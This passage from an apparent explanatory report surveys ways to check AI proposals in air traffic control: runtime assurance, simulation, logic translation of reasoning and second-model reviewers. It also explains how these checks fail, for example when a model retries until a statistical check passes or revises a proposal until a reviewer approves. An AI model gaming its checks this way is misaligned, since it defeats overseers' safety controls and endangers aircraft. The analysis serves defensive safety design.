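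Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when the safety of such a system really is independent of the model inside it. They show that a common way of checking fails this test. Suppose a statistical check wrongly passes 5% of bad options, and the model keeps proposing new ones until something passes. If every option is bad and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in k tries is

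1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If a check wrongly accepts each bad option with a probability of 5%, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one bad option is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. This can happen without the model intending to get round the check, because people normally use these models by retrying. The increase depends on how the errors are related, and retrying adds nothing if the check makes the same error on every option.

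As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the checker determine the full set of permitted actions before the model chooses, and limit the probability that the set contains even one bad action. If the model has no other way to send commands, even a malicious model can choose from the set without raising the calculated limit on the risk. That limit is the sum of the risks at each decision, plus a remaining risk from the fallback and the design. At a risk of one in a million per decision, 2,000 decisions a day would add up to a risk of as much as one in 500 per day.

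The closest-approach formula has an advantage here because it always gives the same answer for the same data. If the 10-degree turn were requested fifty times, it would fail the check every time. The only uncertainty is then in the data about where the aircraft are.

### Simulating an instruction before issuing it

A single formula can't account for wind, slow pilot responses and the effects of one instruction on the next. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, which tests every manoeuvre in a detailed simulation of the airspace before issuing it. Mallard uses written rules and no language model, but the same test could screen a language model's proposals.

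Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It draws up an efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector and each one due within 15 minutes, as if there were no conflicts.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, in normal conditions and with varied winds and delayed pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which radio contact fails and every aircraft continues on its last instruction.
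3. It takes the earliest conflict and tries standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving two head-on aircraft into parallel lanes, then a descent, then a climb.
4. After each change it simulates the whole sector again. If the change causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, and it goes back to another solution if it still has no safe plan after three changes.
5. If it runs out of solutions, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests.

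The Delft planner did not test the whole sector after each change when it sent two aircraft to 36,200 feet. Mallard also ties many instructions to positions rather than times, for example "resume the route once the aircraft are more than 5 miles apart", so a headwind doesn't make the instruction unsafe.

Mallard's safety comes partly from the layout of the airspace. It is designed for sectors where aircraft follow satellite-guided lanes 7 miles apart and stay within a mile of the centre line, so aircraft in neighbouring lanes remain at least 5 miles apart even if both drift inward. If bad weather forced aircraft off the lanes, people would take back control. Mallard may also be unable to handle dense clusters of aircraft, because it solves conflicts two aircraft at a time.

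British controllers who walked through example scenarios found Mallard's logic familiar and its manoeuvres sound. In early tests on a few training scenarios, it resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues give no success rates, so the design is promising but unproven.

Mallard can also produce explanations, but it does so differently from a language model, by recording which conflict it found, which solution it tried and which condition triggered each instruction. The record lists the steps the program actually took, so it is not an explanation composed afterwards. Kent and colleagues would still keep most of it off the controller's screen during live traffic and save it for training and review.

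### The system on board

Airliners also carry an airborne collision avoidance system, which doesn't depend on the controller. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, usually less than a minute before the closest approach, tells the pilots to climb or descend. It works the same way whether a person or a language model issued the last air traffic control instruction.

This protection fails if two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and already too close for any manoeuvre they can fly to separate them. It also depends on the pilots following the system. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their system's instruction to climb, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

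Designers of drone traffic systems plan for a similar last layer. In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026), a trained policy shapes traffic flow, and a separate safety mechanism would intervene only when loss of separation is imminent.

### Translating reasoning into logic

The checks so far ignore what the model wrote. It is also possible to check the writing itself, which might catch a faulty argument before it leads to a bad instruction. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, do this by translating a chain of thought into formal logic:

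1. A language model turns each written step into a logical formula.
2. A conventional logic program checks whether the formula contradicts the earlier steps or follows from them.
3. If it does neither, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense, and the logic program tests whether the premise closes the gap.
4. As an option, another language-model call judges whether each premise is acceptable.

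This could help with the Heron 21 explanation, which leaves out the premise that no other aircraft will be in the way at flight level 340. If a translation included this premise, someone could check it against the radar and find Teal 40.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column below gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right, calculated from their figures.

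| Questions | Right answers overall | Reasoning that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 5.1 |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 1.7 |
| Biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 1.2 |

The check works well on puzzles with explicit rules but adds little in biomedicine, where its factor is no better than that of the hypothetical reviewer who reads explanations and finds them convincing. The check is also strict, and in tax law it passed the reasoning behind only about one in six correct answers. An air traffic agent that could act only after its reasoning passed the check would fall back on its safe controller most of the time.

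A logic program can prove only what the formula states, so mistranslation is an obvious weak point. *SymDiag* (2026) guards against this by translating each step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly, and flagging steps where the two versions are incompatible. Both translations can still contain the same mistake. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step as a model reasons and returns to the first one that fails. It notes that researchers have explored this kind of checking much less for ordinary language than for mathematics and programming.

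In computer-checked mathematics, a program can verify every step of an argument, whoever or whatever wrote it. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and that the checking program is sound.

### Checking the facts

Logic can't show that a premise about the traffic is true. Feng and colleagues' method takes its premises from documents and common sense, so a chain of thought that begins with a wrong altitude could pass the check at every step. A separate program would have to compare each stated position, level and distance with the radar data.

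Even simple figures need careful checking. According to the Heron 21 explanation, the aircraft will come within about two miles of each other, because Plover 6 will be two miles short of the crossing point when Heron 21 gets there. If the tracks cross at right angles, the formula gives a closest distance of 1.5 miles, because the aircraft are nearest a few seconds later. The statement is true, but the program needs a rule for how much error "about" allows, and a rule loose enough to accept this figure might accept a dangerous error elsewhere.

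A program that can check the stated distance can also check the instruction directly, so the fact check is mostly useful as a warning. If the model states that flight level 340 is free and the radar shows Teal 40 there, an engineer learns that the model has missed an aircraft. The fact check can't reveal the list pattern, because everything in that explanation is true.

A check on a decision can also provide the reason for rejecting it. In *ADMITBench*, a language model proposes an action for an industrial plant, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and, if not, names the first test it failed. An air traffic version might respond to a proposed turn with "rejected: 2.5 miles from aircraft B, minimum 5". This is a better explanation than most models would write because it states exactly why the turn was refused.

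### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review text that no formal method can handle, and it needs no special notation. Its measured error rates vary so much between tasks that none can safely be assumed for air traffic. In 2025, o3 reviewed runs in METR's tests and missed under 1% of those that used a clue, while Zaman and Srivastava's judge missed 69% of the mentions of a hint. The 2026 grader of translated activations disagreed with researchers on 3% of cases.

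When two models share errors, more unsafe instructions can get through than the reviewer's average miss rate suggests. In a hypothetical set of 100 unsafe instructions, a reviewer that misses 5% at random lets five through. If it instead has the same blind spot as the first model for 30 of them and misses 5% of the other 70, about 34 get through, nearly seven times as many. Nobody seems to have published how often two language models make the same mistake about an air traffic instruction.

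A model and its verifier are likely to miss some of the same errors. *SymStep* (2026) observes that when a model verifies its own claims, errors can go undetected and accumulate. Grosvenor and colleagues add that even a different model often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. They compare the problem to nuclear plants, where identical copies of software fail together and engineers guard against this by using different designs. A geometric calculation is a better check on separation than another language model because it differs far more from the model being checked. EASA also asks for this kind of independence when it allows organisations to skip tool qualification if they fully verify a tool's outputs.

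Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend using automated judges to screen large numbers of controller messages and having people review the messages on which the judges disagree. This makes good use of reviewers' time, but when the judges make the same error, they agree, and the message never reaches a person.

The first model's explanation may sway a reviewer that reads it, as it does people. Engineers could reduce that risk by giving the reviewer only the traffic data and the proposed instruction, and asking it to look for a conflict. They would also need to limit retries, because if the first model can keep revising its proposal until the reviewer approves, the reviewer may eventually approve an unsafe one by mistake.

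### What the checks miss

The rules in the check may be wrong or incomplete. A program that checks only for the 5-mile minimum would approve a small aircraft flying 6 miles behind one of the largest jets, where wake turbulence can require 8. Mathematical proof helps find some of these errors. Engineers trying to prove a conflict-prevention algorithm correct have found faults at the final step that more ordinary methods had missed. But a proof shows only that the program follows its specification. A proof that treats distances as exact numbers may also not hold for the real program, because computers round numbers.

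A correct rule can still fail if its input data is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that errors in drones' position and speed can reduce the chance of detecting a conflict on a single check to below 50% when the breach lies at the edge of the look-ahead time. Repeating the check as the drones approach gives more chances to detect the conflict. The problem is smaller for airliners because their 5-mile minimum separation is large compared with ordinary navigation errors, while drones may keep only 50 to 200 metres apart.

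In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared two ways of dealing with inaccurate satellite positioning. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, each flown by a trained policy that could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Position errors could reach 60 metres per drone in each direction, so two drones that seemed 200 metres apart might be only 80 metres apart, less than the 100-metre minimum separation.

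Both methods calculated the most dangerous traffic consistent with the data. One checked the policy's chosen action against that worst case and replaced the action if necessary, which barely improved safety. The other gave the policy the worst case as its input, which cut near collisions by 90%. This shows that checking an action after the policy has chosen it may be too late to repair a decision based on wrong positions. The check looked only one second ahead, so the result isn't evidence against checks that look further ahead, such as Mallard's.

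No check can recover information missing from the data, and Wan and colleagues prove how this limits a checker. Suppose Teal 40's transponder has failed and the radar picture looks the same whether or not Teal 40 is at flight level 340. A checker that wrongly permits the descent at most 1% of the time when Teal 40 is there must also refuse it at least 99% of the time when the level is free. Another sensor might avoid this trade-off, but better software using the same data can't.

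A straight-line calculation also misses later conflicts that begin when an aircraft makes a planned turn. Rahman and colleagues suggest checking the intended new course as well, and forbidding any change that would create a conflict within the look-ahead time. They note that solving conflicts locally can set off a chain of new ones in dense traffic. Simulating further ahead catches more of these, but the predictions become less certain.

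An instruction can also keep an aircraft clear of others and still endanger it later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters for self-driving vehicles test for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its later checkpoints, avoid closed areas and stay within its remaining budget. An air traffic agent could likewise keep an aircraft separated from others while sending it on detours until it ran short of fuel. Engineers can add a test for fuel, but only if they think of it and the system receives the fuel data.

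Some decisions can't be verified with a simple test. Suppose one aircraft has 20 minutes of fuel left, another has a passenger who may be having a heart attack, and both need the same runway. Either landing order would pass a separation check. A rule that emergencies go first doesn't decide between two emergencies, and a rule that fuel always outranks illness would give the wrong answer when the low-fuel aircraft can safely land second and the patient can't wait.

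Written reasons are more useful here because the decision depends on a comparison that people can dispute. A controller can check the fuel figure with one crew and ask the other about the passenger's condition, without knowing how the model arrived at its preferred order. The automatic checks can keep the aircraft separated, but the fuel and the passenger's condition still limit how long the controller has to decide.
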